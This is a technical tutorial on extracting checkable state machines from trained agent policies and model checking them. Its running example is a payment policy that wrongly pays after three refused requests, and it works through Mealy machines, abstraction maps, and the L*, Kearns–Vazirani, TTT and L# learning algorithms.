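# Extracting checkable state machines from learned agent policies

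## Policies, state machines and model checking

Automata learning is a software engineering technique for working out what a black box does. A program feeds the box sequences of inputs, records the outputs, and builds a finite state machine that gives the same outputs. Engineers use the technique on devices whose source code they cannot see, and researchers have since applied it to trained policies. A policy is a trained system's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far. The system may be a recurrent neural network (which reads its inputs one at a time and carries a vector of numbers forward as its memory), a transformer, or a language model that acts as an agent by calling tools. Nobody can tell from such a system's weights what it will do after an unusual sequence of events, but if the extracted state machine has a few dozen states, a program can search all of it for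 unsafe behaviour.

Such a search matters most where nobody can undo the action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to specify and verify what language-model agents do, gives the examples of a misconfigured deployment, a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised financial transaction.

### What testing leaves unseen

People usually check a policy by running it many times and observing what happens. But a policy with memory responds to its whole history, and with only three input events there are 59,049 histories of length ten and about 3.5 billion of length twenty. A test suite covers only a sample of these, and it covers the frequent ones best.

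Testing can miss faults that appear only under a particular sequence of circumstances. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with such a fault. A planner chooses the path. A safety system brakes hard whenever the car strays from the path and comes too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limits how quickly the car can steer at low speed, to protect the mechanism. When the car accelerates from a low speed in a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, it cannot steer sharply enough, so it drifts towards the barrier and brakes. Braking slows it further, which tightens the steering limit, and the car can end up stopping and starting at the corner in the middle of an intersection. Testing each part separately would not reveal the fault, because each part works as intended.

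Random testing still competes well with more sophisticated methods. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to imitate 30 random automata and checked them against specifications in 138 cases. Random sampling found violations in 122 cases, and their method, which combines automata learning with model checking, found them in 109. Faults were evidently common in these networks. But the violations that sampling found were 111 symbols long on average, against 11 for the combined method, and it is hard to tell from a long random string what went wrong. When sampling finds no violations, it supports only a bound on the error rate under the distribution the tester used. Inputs from an attacker, or from a broken upstream system that keeps resending the same request, follow a different distribution.

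A model checker explores every possible execution of a finite model and either confirms that all of them meet the specification or returns one that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). It can do this even when there are infinitely many executions because the model has a finite number of states. What can follow from a state doesn't depend on how the execution reached it, so the checker has to visit each state only once.

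A model checker's proof holds for the model and not for the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out. For a trained policy, someone first has to build or extract that model.

### A payment policy and its machine

Suppose a company trains a policy to release payments. The policy receives three kinds of event: a new invoice (n), an approval (a) and a payment request (r). Each of these is a symbol, the set {n, a, r} is the policy's alphabet, and a finite sequence of symbols, such as narr, is a word. The policy outputs pay or refuse on r, and nothing on n or a. It should pay only if an approval has arrived since the most recent invoice or payment.

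Training left the policy with a flaw: three refused requests in a row put it in the same state as an approval would, so it pays the fourth. It may have learned this because people in the training data who kept asking usually had a reason. Here is the policy's true machine, with the next state and output for each symbol. It starts in U0.

| State | on n | on a | on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | U0, – | A, – | U1, refuse |
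| U1 | U0, – | A, – | U2, refuse |
| U2 | U0, – | A, – | A, refuse |
| A | U0, – | A, – | U0, pay |

On the input word rrrr, the machine moves from U0 through U1, U2 and A, then back to U0, and outputs refuse, refuse, refuse, pay. A correct policy would need only two states, "approved" and "not approved".

A machine like this, with an output on every transition, is a Mealy machine. Formally, it is a tuple (S, s₀, I, O, δ, λ), where S is a finite set of states, s₀ the start state, I the input alphabet, O the output alphabet, δ: S × I → S the transition function and λ: S × I → O the output function. A Moore machine instead attaches the output to the state it enters, which can require more states. The payment policy needs six states as a Moore machine, because U0 splits in two depending on whether it is entered with a payment, and A splits in two depending on whether it is entered with a refusal.

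A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a word and either accepts or rejects it. It is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F) of states, alphabet, transition function, start state and accepting states, and it accepts a word if reading the word from q₀ ends in a state in F. The set of words it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly that language.

### When a small machine exists

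After the history a and after the history rrr, the numbers inside the trained network will almost surely differ. Yet whatever comes next, the policy gives the same outputs in both cases. No experiment from outside could show which of the two had happened, so a machine can use one state for both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem about regular languages in the 1950s, and it carries over to Mealy machines, as Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, sets out. Write P(w) for the last output the policy gives on the word w. Two histories u and v are equivalent if

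P(uw) = P(vw) for every non-empty continuation w.

This relation divides all possible histories into classes, which are the states of the smallest exact machine. The start state is the class of the empty history. When the machine reads a symbol i, it moves from the class of w to the class of wi and outputs P(wi). An exact finite machine exists if and only if there are finitely many classes.

The payment policy needs four states. The continuation r separates A from the rest, since the policy pays only in A. The continuation rr separates U2 from U0 and U1, because from U2 the second request succeeds, and rrr separates U1 from U0. Any smaller machine would get some history wrong, but a designer can draw a larger one. Frohme uses the example of a coffee machine whose diagram has seven states, but no sequence of button presses can tell two of them apart, so a learner working from behaviour finds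 six.

Some policies have no exact finite machine. Suppose the payment policy stored its approvals and made one payment for each, with no limit on how many it could store. Six requests in a row would then give different outputs after five approvals than after six. Any two different numbers of approvals can be told apart in the same way, so there are infinitely many classes. If the policy could store at most ten approvals, eleven states would be enough. Trained networks may well have no exact finite machine either, since recurrent networks can in general express more than finite automata can, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues note. On real hardware, numbers have finite precision, so the number of states is finite in principle, but this helps little if that number is astronomically large.

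Whether extraction can work for a given policy depends on how many classes its histories fall into, a number its designers did not choose and usually do not know. The network's size does not determine this number, since a network with billions of weights may have four classes and a tiny one that counts may have infinitely many.

### Safety properties and the product

A safety property requires that something bad never happen. More precisely, every run that violates the property has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this definition for shielding reinforcement-learning agents from unsafe actions. "No invoice is paid without approval" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can undo the violation. "Every approved invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property,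 because the payment might still come however long an invoice has waited. A safety property is regular if a DFA accepts exactly its bad prefixes, and that DFA is called the property automaton.

The property automaton for the payment policy reads events together with their outputs and has three states. It starts in N, which means no valid approval is in force. An approval moves it to V, and a new invoice or a payment moves it from V back to N. A payment in N moves it to B (bad), which it never leaves. Refusals don't change the state.

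To check the policy's machine, one runs both side by side on the same events and keeps track of the pair of states. This is the product of the two machines. Safety then becomes a question about reachability: can the product get from its start to any pair containing B? Searching outwards from (U0, N), a model checker finds this path, each step being a request:

(U0, N) → (U1, N) → (U2, N) → (A, N) → (U0, B)

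No shorter violation exists. The search visits only six of the product's twelve possible pairs in exploring everything up to the first bad payment. The fault is at the pair (A, N). The policy uses one state for both "approved" and "asked three times", while the property automaton distinguishes them, and the conflict appears in the product.

### Chance and partial observation

So far, events could come in any order and the only question was whether a bad payment was possible. Often it also matters how likely one is, which depends on the policy's environment. A Markov chain is a transition system in which the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If the three payment symbols arrive independently and equally often, the policy's machine becomes a Markov chain. In the long run, one event in 180 is then an unapproved payment, and one payment in 21 is unapproved.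 If requests make up only a tenth of the traffic, and invoices and approvals share the rest equally, unapproved payments drop to about one event in 20,000. A tester who replayed 10,000 messages from this traffic would more likely than not see nothing wrong. The model checker's yes-or-no answer is the same for both traffic mixes because the machine is the same.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a Markov chain with choices. In each state s the policy picks an action a, and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). (In reinforcement learning there is also a reward, which plays no part in checking safety.) If the policy is memoryless, choosing action a in state s with probability π(a | s), then fixing the policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain with

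P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Goodall and Belardinelli use the product construction here too, pairing each state of the MDP with a state of the property automaton. The probability of staying safe is one minus the probability of ever reaching a pair marked unsafe. Computing this takes time polynomial in the number of pairs.

Memoryless policies therefore don't need extraction, at least when a finite model of the environment is available. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that queries the language model once for its action in every state the policy can reach, builds the resulting Markov chain, and passes it to a model checker.

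In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), however, the policy receives observations instead of the state. The payment policy, for example, sees messages but not the ledger, so it has to remember whether an approval is in force. Once the policy depends on its history, the states of the Markov chain are all possible histories, as *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) explains, and there are infinitely many of them. The chain stays finite if the policy is a finite-state controller, which has finitely many memory states and picks its action from its memory state and the current observation. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network as a policy, restricted it to finite memory, and verified the resulting finite Markov chain.

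### From policy to verdict

Extraction builds the finite machine from the policy's behaviour in a fixed sequence of steps. An analyst first chooses the symbols and an abstraction map that turns raw observations, actions or messages into them. A learning algorithm, classically L*, then builds a hypothesis, either by running the policy on words it selects or from recorded runs. Next the analyst looks for counterexamples, which are words on which the hypothesis and the policy disagree, and the learner uses each one to refine the machine. Finite testing of a black box cannot guarantee that no counterexamples remain, so the analyst also measures how far the machine still differs from the policy. The model checker then searches the product of the machine and the property. If it finds a violation, the analyst replays it on the policy. The fault is real if the policy does the same bad thing. Otherwise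 the violation is spurious, and the word becomes a new counterexample for the learner.

Learning a state machine from a system and then model checking it already works on ordinary devices. In *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025) applied this method to Austrian passport chips and a car's control unit. The machine learned from the passports had six states. After translation into the model checker's language, a full search covered 395 states in about four and a half seconds and found no violation. The machine learned from the control unit had eight states, and the check found a defect the team already knew from earlier work. In one authenticated state, the unit answered a wrong security key with a success code. The passport result depends on the learned machine being complete, and the evidence for that was 150 random walks of 40 to 50 symbols each.

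A passport chip follows a written protocol that is already more or less a state machine, but a neural network isn't designed as one, and its behaviour can be much messier than its task. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues extracted automata from their networks before checking them, the results averaged 319 states, although the networks had learned from automata with at most 30. Their method that combines extraction with checking produced automata averaging 26 states, but it stops as soon as it confirms a violation, without describing the rest of the policy. The gap between policy and state machine is wider for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found none that carried out model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, where a plan may run to hundreds of actions.

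One can always get a smaller machine by tolerating more disagreement with the policy, but that machine may then pass a check that the policy would fail. In the payment example, a learner that never tries four requests in a row will settle on the two-state machine of the correct policy. This machine agrees with the trained policy on every word the learner has tried, and it passes the check even though the trained policy still pays the fourth request. The question is whether, for policies people would deploy, a machine can be both small enough to check and close enough to the policy for the result to apply to the policy as well.

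## Choosing the symbols and the boundary of the model

Before a learner runs its first query, an analyst decides which system the machine will describe and which events it can tell apart. A mistake in either decision can produce a small machine that fits all the data and passes its check even though the policy is unsafe.

### The policy alone or the closed loop

The boundary can go around the policy alone. The machine then describes how the policy responds to any inputs it might receive, in any order. The four-state payment machine is a model of this kind. If the boundary also includes the environment, the two form a closed loop in which the policy's actions influence what it receives next, and the machine describes only what they do together.

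Suppose the payment policy has a single client, a billing program that never sends more than three requests in a row. After the third, it waits for a new invoice or an approval. The client can be modeled as a state machine with four states, which count consecutive requests from zero to three. A search of the client, policy and property automaton together reaches eight combinations of states, none of which contains B, so the flawed policy is safe with this client. After rrr, the policy is in state A without a valid approval, but the next event has to be either an invoice, which returns it to U0, or an approval, which makes the next payment legitimate.

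Suppose the analyst had instead learned a machine from recorded traffic between the client and the policy. The recordings never contain four requests in a row, so the learner produces the correct policy's two-state machine. If somebody later raises the client's limit to four requests, the analyst can reuse the policy-only model and only has to write a new client model and repeat the search, which finds the bad payment. The machine learned from the closed loop wrongly predicts a fourth refusal, and the recordings contain nothing that contradicts this prediction.

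A policy-only model is harder to learn, though. The learner has to cover words that no real environment sends, and it needs a way to feed the policy any word. *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System* (Faghihi, 2026) is a thesis on an aircraft autopilot, a conventional controller that is also a black box to a learner. Feeding it arbitrary words was impractical because the autopilot ran in a closed loop with a simulated aeroplane, so every query would have required a complete simulated flight. Faghihi learned from recorded 25-second runs instead, then checked whether the aircraft moved towards a commanded altitude one stage at a time. In the more lenient version of these checks, 63 of 144 results were vacuous because the situation in question never occurred in the runs used for learning. Faghihi attributes this to how the runs were selected rather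 than to a gap in the autopilot's behaviour, but the learned machine still can't be used to check those situations.

One can also learn the environment separately. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, built an MDP of a slippery gridworld from the runs of an agent exploring it. They left the choice of action open and used the MDP to block actions that were too risky. The product of such a model and a policy-only machine is again a model of the closed loop, and one can change either half without relearning the other. But the environment model is reliable only where the exploring agent went.

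### What an abstraction map does

Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, put the abstraction map in a separate component between the learner and the system, called a mapper. When the learner chooses an abstract symbol, the mapper picks a concrete input that belongs to it, sends that to the system, and translates the system's output back into a symbol. The mapper can have a memory of its own. Its abstraction function has the form

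abstr: R × (I ∪ O) → X ∪ Y,

where R is the set of mapper states, I and O are the concrete inputs and outputs, and X and Y are the abstract ones.

Their example is a login procedure in which a user registers a name and password once and then logs in with them. There are infinitely many possible names and passwords, but a mapper that stores the registered pair needs only four input symbols: register, correct login, wrong login and log out. A mapper without memory could not tell correct logins from wrong ones, since the same password can be right in one run and wrong in another.

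Aarts and colleagues also prove that if a machine covers all of the system's abstract behaviour, then its translation back into concrete inputs and outputs covers all of the concrete behaviour. The translation may also allow behaviour the system doesn't have. A safety check on it can therefore raise false alarms but can't miss a violation, provided the symbols can express the safety property.

### Where the symbols come from

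The simplest map keeps only the type of each event in a log and drops its content, as the payment alphabet {n, a, r} does. The logs of language-model agents often have ready-made types, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. Suppose each approval names an invoice, and the policy accepts an approval of invoice 17 as grounds for paying invoice 18. The word nar then covers both the proper case and the improper one, so no property automaton over these symbols can express the fault, and the check passes. A mapper that stores the latest invoice number could split a into "matching approval" and "other approval". An analyst can look for this problem before any learning by checking, for each symbol, whether two raw events that map to it could differ in what the property allows next.

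Hand-written predicates give the analyst more control. These are yes/no questions such as "is an approval in force?" or "is the amount over 10,000?", and ProbGuard and other monitors for language-model agents build their states from them. The analyst can keep only the questions relevant to safety, as Tappler, Pranger and colleagues did in their gridworlds. But n predicates give up to 2ⁿ abstract states, so ten allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million. Many combinations never occur, but the available runs are still split among the rest.

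Observations that are vectors of numbers without natural categories can be clustered. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) tried this on four standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft. They reduced the larger observations to a few features, sorted the results into 128 to 512 clusters, and learned an MDP of the environment under an agent's control. The MDPs had 213 to 1,122 states. Without clustering, they would have had 210,000 to 560,000, because no observation occurred twice. To test the models, the team computed a policy from each one and ran it on the original task. In the landing task, the policy landed 81% of the time with features chosen by hand and 35% with features from an automatic method. In the two tasks with results for several cluster counts, more clusters gave better policies but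 took more computation.

Clustering groups observations by numerical similarity, regardless of whether they are safe. So two observations just on either side of a safety limit will usually share a cluster, unless the analyst labels the dangerous ones separately.

Decision trees can put the boundaries between symbols where behaviour changes. In *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (2026), Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues train a tree to predict the system's state from one numeric input at a time, then divide that input into intervals at the tree's cut points. For a commercial network intrusion detector, the tree cut the number of traffic flows at 454 and 3,500. A symbol is one combination of intervals, so three flow levels and two kinds of traffic (attack or normal) make six symbols. Across two systems, the resulting machines had on average 49% fewer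 states and transitions than machines built on experts' abstractions, and were 42% more accurate. The experts' abstractions may have been a weak baseline, since in the group's earlier *Enhancing Automata Learning with Statistical Machine Learning* (2024), the expert suggested dividing each range into three equal parts.

Faghihi's autopilot thesis uses the same method. It labels each moment of a run with one of four outcomes, from "certain fail" to "certain pass", by comparing the altitude with the commanded one. The pitch wheel, the throttle and the commanded altitude predicted the outcome best, and in one example a tree cut the throttle's range at 0.33 and 0.48. The alphabets had 7 to 20 symbols and the machines 20 to 75 states. Cutting the ranges with trees rather than into equal intervals gave fewer states in 21 of 24 cases, and accuracy was 18.5% higher on average. However, the symbols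 predict the outcome only loosely. The groups in the example tree had purities between 0.26 and 0.54, and an even mix of four outcomes scores 0.25 on the usual (Gini) measure.

A learner can also infer the boundaries together with the machine. In *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* by Irie, Waga and Suenaga (2025), each transition carries a predicate, such as an interval of numbers, which the learner generalises from the few concrete values it has tried. When a counterexample reveals a misplaced boundary, the learner adds the new value and moves the boundary. Different states can have different boundaries. The analyst doesn't have to guess the boundaries, but a wrong one stays wrong unless a counterexample exposes it.

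### How a bad map shows itself

A version of the payment policy might also pay any request under 100 euros without approval. This policy is deterministic, but it looks random because r covers requests of every size, so the word r sometimes produces a payment and sometimes a refusal. Howar, Steffen and Merten (2011), in *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement*, call this a major problem of abstraction. Aarts and colleagues report that LearnLib, a widely used learning library, crashes when this happens, and somebody then has to refine the map. Both teams automated this refinement. The tool from Aarts and colleagues handles only systems that compare data values for equality and remember no more than the first and last value of a parameter.

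A crash is the better outcome, because it exposes the clash. If the mapper always turns r into a request for 5,000 euros, the learner never tests small payments and returns a machine that omits them, with no sign of a problem. Aarts and colleagues have their mapper choose concrete inputs at random, which makes a clash more likely to surface.

Repeating exactly the same raw inputs, including amounts, tests whether apparent randomness is real. If the outputs still vary, either the policy is random or something outside the recorded inputs affects it.

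Recorded runs can clash in the same way. Ayoughi and colleagues describe two runs in which an input takes the values 35, 47, 66 in one and 35, 52, 77 in the other. With a middle interval from 40 to 60, both runs become the same word, yet their second steps lead to different states. A deeper tree that cuts at 48 separates them. Deeper trees resolved most of the clashes in their two systems, and the team deleted 0.1% of the runs to remove the rest. Their procedure first deletes the run that clashes with the most others, which is risky for a safety check. If one unsafe run has the same symbols as a hundred ordinary ones, it clashes with all hundred, so the procedure deletes it first.

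Spurious violations found in model checking can also be a sign that the abstraction is at the wrong level. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) attributes them to this problem. It finds the transition whose probability in the learned model differs most from an estimate made on the system, and adds a predicate there.

A map that is too fine requires more queries and data, because a learner must find out where each symbol leads from each state. The payment machine has 4 × 3 = 12 such transitions, and splitting r into ten bands of amounts raises this to 48. If the policy ignores the amount, the exact machine still has four states. The number of states grows when the extra detail goes into outputs or state labels, because states with different labels can't be merged, or when recordings are too sparse to show that two states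 behave alike. On one of the autopilot's data sets, adding the throttle to the pitch wheel doubled the alphabet from 9 symbols to 18, and the number of states rose from 34 to 61.

### Turning a single input into a word

An image classifier takes in its whole input at once, so a learner has no sequence of events to vary. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2021) constructed a sequence in *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, for a network that decided whether a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit showed a 1. They turned every pixel into 0 or 1 and added up each row, so an image became a word of 28 symbols, each a number from 0 to 28. To answer a membership query, they gathered images that matched the word, ran the network on them and took a majority vote.

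They also tried using the whole image as a single symbol. Learning then took six seconds and produced a DFA with two states, but 65% of the words that stood for a 1 also matched images that the network classified otherwise. With one symbol per row, no word in the training data had this problem. This is weak evidence for the map, because the 59,840 images produced 59,745 different words, which left little opportunity for a clash. The map was still too coarse for the network: when the team shuffled the pixels within every row, which leaves the word unchanged, the network's answer changed for 8.6% of images.

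Learning with row symbols took eight hours on average and produced DFAs with an average of 579 states. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 62%, compared with 99% for the network. A small exact machine was unlikely because the network doesn't process an image row by row, and there was no reason to expect it to treat many different top halves alike.

### Which machine fits which policy

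The type of machine depends on the policy's memory, randomness and outputs. For a model of the policy alone, the usual choices are these:

| Policy | Suitable machine |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, no memory | A table from observations to actions |
| Deterministic, with memory, yes/no output | DFA |
| Deterministic, with memory, many outputs | Mealy or Moore machine |
| Deterministic, with memory, numeric inputs | Symbolic Mealy machine |
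| Random, no memory | A table of action probabilities |
| Random, with memory | MDP with the policy's outputs as state labels |

A Mealy machine suits a policy that responds to each event with an action. For example, a deterministic finite-state controller for a POMDP is a Mealy machine with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. Moore machines suit systems that report their current condition, which is why Ayoughi and colleagues chose them for an intrusion detector with outputs such as "safe", "warning" and "alert".

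In the MDP for a random policy, the "choices" are the inputs that the environment might send. The learning algorithms behind the gridworld and landing studies require a deterministic labelled MDP, which means that if one input can lead to two different next states, those states must have different labels. The outputs then always identify the machine's current state. If chance determines both the environment's events and the policy's actions, the closed loop is a Markov chain.

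Keeping only a random policy's most frequent output after each word, as the majority vote on images does, makes the policy deterministic but is a poor choice for a safety check because it can remove rare unsafe actions. If a language-model agent refuses an unapproved payment 999 times in 1,000 and makes the payment once, the resulting machine always refuses.

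## Learning the machine from queries or from recorded runs

Once the analyst has settled on the symbols, the number of states and where each symbol leads from each state are still unknown. An active learner finds these by choosing words and running the policy on them, while a passive learner has only a fixed set of recorded runs. Being able to choose the words makes an efficient exact method possible. With a fixed set of runs, even finding the smallest machine that fits them is intractable in general.

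### The observation table

The standard active method is L*, which Angluin introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of query about an unknown machine. In a membership query, the learner submits one word and receives the machine's output. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete hypothesis and receives either "correct" or a counterexample. Angluin later showed that neither kind alone is enough to learn a DFA in a polynomial number of queries, as Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager recount in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*. For a trained policy, a membership query is a run. Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a black box, so in practice testing replaces it, but L* is easier to understand if one first assumes a perfect teacher.

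L* stores its answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a word that leads to some state, and each column to a suffix, a word to try from there. The entry in row s and column e is P(se), the policy's last output on s followed by e. Two words whose rows differ must lead to different states, but words whose rows agree may do so too, because the table may lack the column that would separate them.

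L* picks out some of the row words as access words, which stand for the states found so far. The set S of access words starts with only the empty word ε, and the table also has a row for each access word extended by one symbol. Before L* can build a hypothesis, the table must meet two conditions, which *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024) defines as follows:

- The table is closed if, for every access word s and symbol i, the row of si equals the row of some access word.
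- It is consistent if, whenever two access words s and s′ have equal rows, the rows of si and s′i are equal too, for every symbol i.

Closedness ensures that every transition leads to a known state, and consistency ensures that it leads to only one. When the table isn't closed, some si has a row that matches no access word's row, and L* makes that si a new access word. When the table isn't consistent, two access words s and s′ have the same row, but the rows of si and s′i differ in some column e. L* then adds the column ie, which separates s from s′. Once both conditions hold, each distinct row among the access words becomes a state. The row of ε is the start state, and symbol i leads from the row of s to the row of si.

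### L* on the payment policy

For the payment policy, the first columns are the single symbols n, a and r. The policy never outputs anything on n or a, so only column r carries information. In that column ε has "refuse", and so do n and r, but a has "pay". No access word has that row yet, so the table isn't closed, and a becomes an access word. Its extensions an, aa and ar give refuse, pay and refuse, which are all known rows. The table is now closed and consistent:

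| Access word | r |
|---|---|
| ε | refuse |
| a | pay |

The hypothesis is the two-state machine that describes a correct policy. L* has queried 21 words, none longer than three symbols, and a model checker would accept the hypothesis.

The teacher now returns the counterexample rrrr. The hypothesis predicts four refusals, but the policy pays the fourth request. Of the 81 words of length four, rrrr is the only counterexample, and no shorter one exists.

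There is more than one way to use it. Angluin's version makes all its prefixes access words, whereas a variant by Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli adds all its suffixes as columns, as *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) explains. The suffixes of rrrr are r, which the table already has, and rr, rrr and rrrr. With these columns, r no longer has the same row as ε, so it becomes an access word. Its extension rr has another new row and becomes one as well. The extension rrr has the same row as a, and the table is closed:

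| Access word | r | rr | rrr | rrrr | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay | U0 |
| r | refuse | refuse | pay | refuse | U1 |
| rr | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse | U2 |
| a | pay | refuse | refuse | refuse | A |

These are the policy's four true states. The flaw appears in the table as equal rows for rrr and a. The full table, with all the extensions and the columns n and a, has 78 entries, but 27 runs of the policy are enough to fill it because each run also gives the outputs for its prefixes.

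Consistency can't fail here because no two access words share a row, and *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) names this as an advantage of the suffix method. In Angluin's version, consistency can fail. Adding r, rr, rrr and rrrr as access words gives ε and rr the same row, but the policy refuses one more request after ε, while one more request after rr leaves it ready to pay. L* repairs this by adding the column rr, and a second repair adds the column rrr. The result is the same four states, with six access words instead of four.

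### What the queries cost

Let N be the number of states of the smallest exact machine, k the number of symbols and m the length of the longest counterexample. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* needs at most N equivalence queries. It also needs on the order of kmN² membership queries, according to the survey *Model Learning* (2019). This is because up to N counterexamples can each add m prefixes as access words, each access word has k extensions, and each row can have about N columns.

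Most of those prefixes are redundant, because a counterexample contains one step where the hypothesis moves to the wrong state. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found this step by binary search. Their method takes the state that the hypothesis reaches after the first i symbols, and runs the policy on that state's access word followed by the rest of the counterexample. For i = 0 this input is the counterexample itself, so the policy's output differs from the hypothesis's. For late values of i the two outputs match, so they must switch from differing to matching somewhere in between. Finding that point takes about log m queries.

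On rrrr, the change comes right after the first symbol, so r becomes an access word and rrr a column. The new hypothesis has three states, still refuses every request without an approval, and would still pass the safety check. But rrrr is still a counterexample, and searching it again produces rr and the fourth state. The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* contain a similar example, in which the learner gets the same counterexample twice while learning a machine that counts letters modulo four.

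Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree. Its inner nodes are suffixes, its branches are outputs, and its leaves are states. To find the state a word leads to, the learner starts at the root, runs the word followed by the node's suffix, and follows the branch for the resulting output, repeating this until it reaches a leaf. For the payment policy, the root could be r, with "pay" leading to A and "refuse" leading to the suffix rrr. There, "pay" leads to U1 and "refuse" leads to rr, which separates U2 from U0. Sorting all twelve transitions this way takes 25 queries, while a table with the same three suffixes needs 36.

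A discrimination tree can still fill up with long suffixes taken from long counterexamples, and the learner then has to run the whole suffix for every later word that passes such a node. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) describes TTT, a learner designed to store no redundant observations, which replaces these suffixes with shorter ones. In *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) recommend TTT for counterexamples that a monitor catches after days of operation.

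For a machine with 100 states, ten symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the upper bounds are as follows, ignoring constant factors. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems* (2017) gives the Kearns–Vazirani bound, and Kruger and colleagues give the TTT bound.

| Learner | Membership queries | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L* | kmN² | 100,000,000 |
| Kearns–Vazirani | N²(Nk + m) | 20,000,000 |
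| TTT | kN² + N log m | about 101,000 |

No learner can do much better than the last figure in the worst case. Kruger and colleagues prove that any learner may need about (k − 1)N²/4 queries, which is 22,050 in this example, if each failed equivalence query counts as 49 membership queries.

Counting only queries makes the newer algorithms look more efficient than they are, though, because a query can be long. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, also count input symbols. Their algorithm L# matches TTT's bound on queries, but its bound on symbols is kmN² + Nm log m, or about 101 million in the example. If each symbol requires a call to a language model, the number of symbols determines whether learning the machine is affordable.

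A learner that uses fewer membership queries can need more equivalence queries. According to *Model Learning*, L* uses more membership queries than the tree-based learners, but it collects more information and so produces fewer wrong hypotheses. When testing replaces the teacher, each equivalence query becomes a large batch of test runs, and Kruger and colleagues note that on larger benchmarks these test runs outnumber the runs used for learning.

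They also describe a version of L# that avoids equivalence queries by trying all words up to length h from each state. This works when words that short can separate any two states, and they observe that one or two symbols are often enough in practical applications. The payment policy would need h = 3, because no word shorter than rrr separates U0 from U1. If the flaw took ten refusals to appear, the learner would need h = 10 and would have 59,049 words to try from every state. Safety checks are mostly meant to find faults with long or odd triggers, so a value of h that suits typical network protocols may miss them.

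### One wrong answer

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) points out that the original L* algorithm is deterministic rather than statistical. L* treats any difference between two rows of its observation table as proof of two states, so a single wrong answer to a query can add a spurious state to the machine.

Suppose the payment policy makes one error, on the word aarr, and pays both requests instead of only the first. The row of aa should equal the row of a, but now it also has "pay" under rr. It matches no existing access word's row, so L* makes aa an access word. That adds a row for aar, where the same stored answer appears under r, and this row is new too. L* learns a machine with six states instead of four, including a violation in which one approval period covers two payments. If the analyst replays aarr, the policy most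 likely refuses the second request. L* then has two different outputs for the same word and no rule for handling them.

Vaandrager and colleagues show that once L# finds two states to be apart, no later observation changes that. This is a strength when the system is deterministic, but when it is noisy, more queries can't correct a distinction that the learner drew in error.

The number of errors grows with the size of the table. For 100 states, ten symbols and 100 columns, the table has about 100,000 entries, so an error rate of 1% produces about a thousand wrong ones. Running each word five times and keeping the majority output reduces this to about one. But the majority output hides rare unsafe actions, so repetition is safe only if the variation comes from the test equipment, not the policy. If the policy itself is random, it is better to make it deterministic (for a language model, by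 always taking the most probable token) or to learn a probabilistic machine. Making the policy deterministic changes the system under study, since the deployed agent may still sample.

Extra states in an extracted automaton can reflect real behaviour of the policy. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used trained recurrent networks as the teacher for L*. The networks were deterministic, so every state in the extracted automaton reflected a real difference in how the network responded to inputs. For some networks, the automaton grew past 30,000 states. Long counterexamples often made it much larger without making it generalise better, so Weiss and colleagues always gave the learner the shortest one available. An analyst who gets an unexpectedly large automaton can repeat some of the words that created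 the extra states. If the policy gives the same answers, its behaviour really is that complicated.

### Merging recorded runs

A passive learner first arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree. The root is the empty history, each node is a history that occurs in the data, and runs with a common beginning share a path. The tree reproduces the data but has no transitions beyond it. To generalise, the learner merges nodes that might be the same state.

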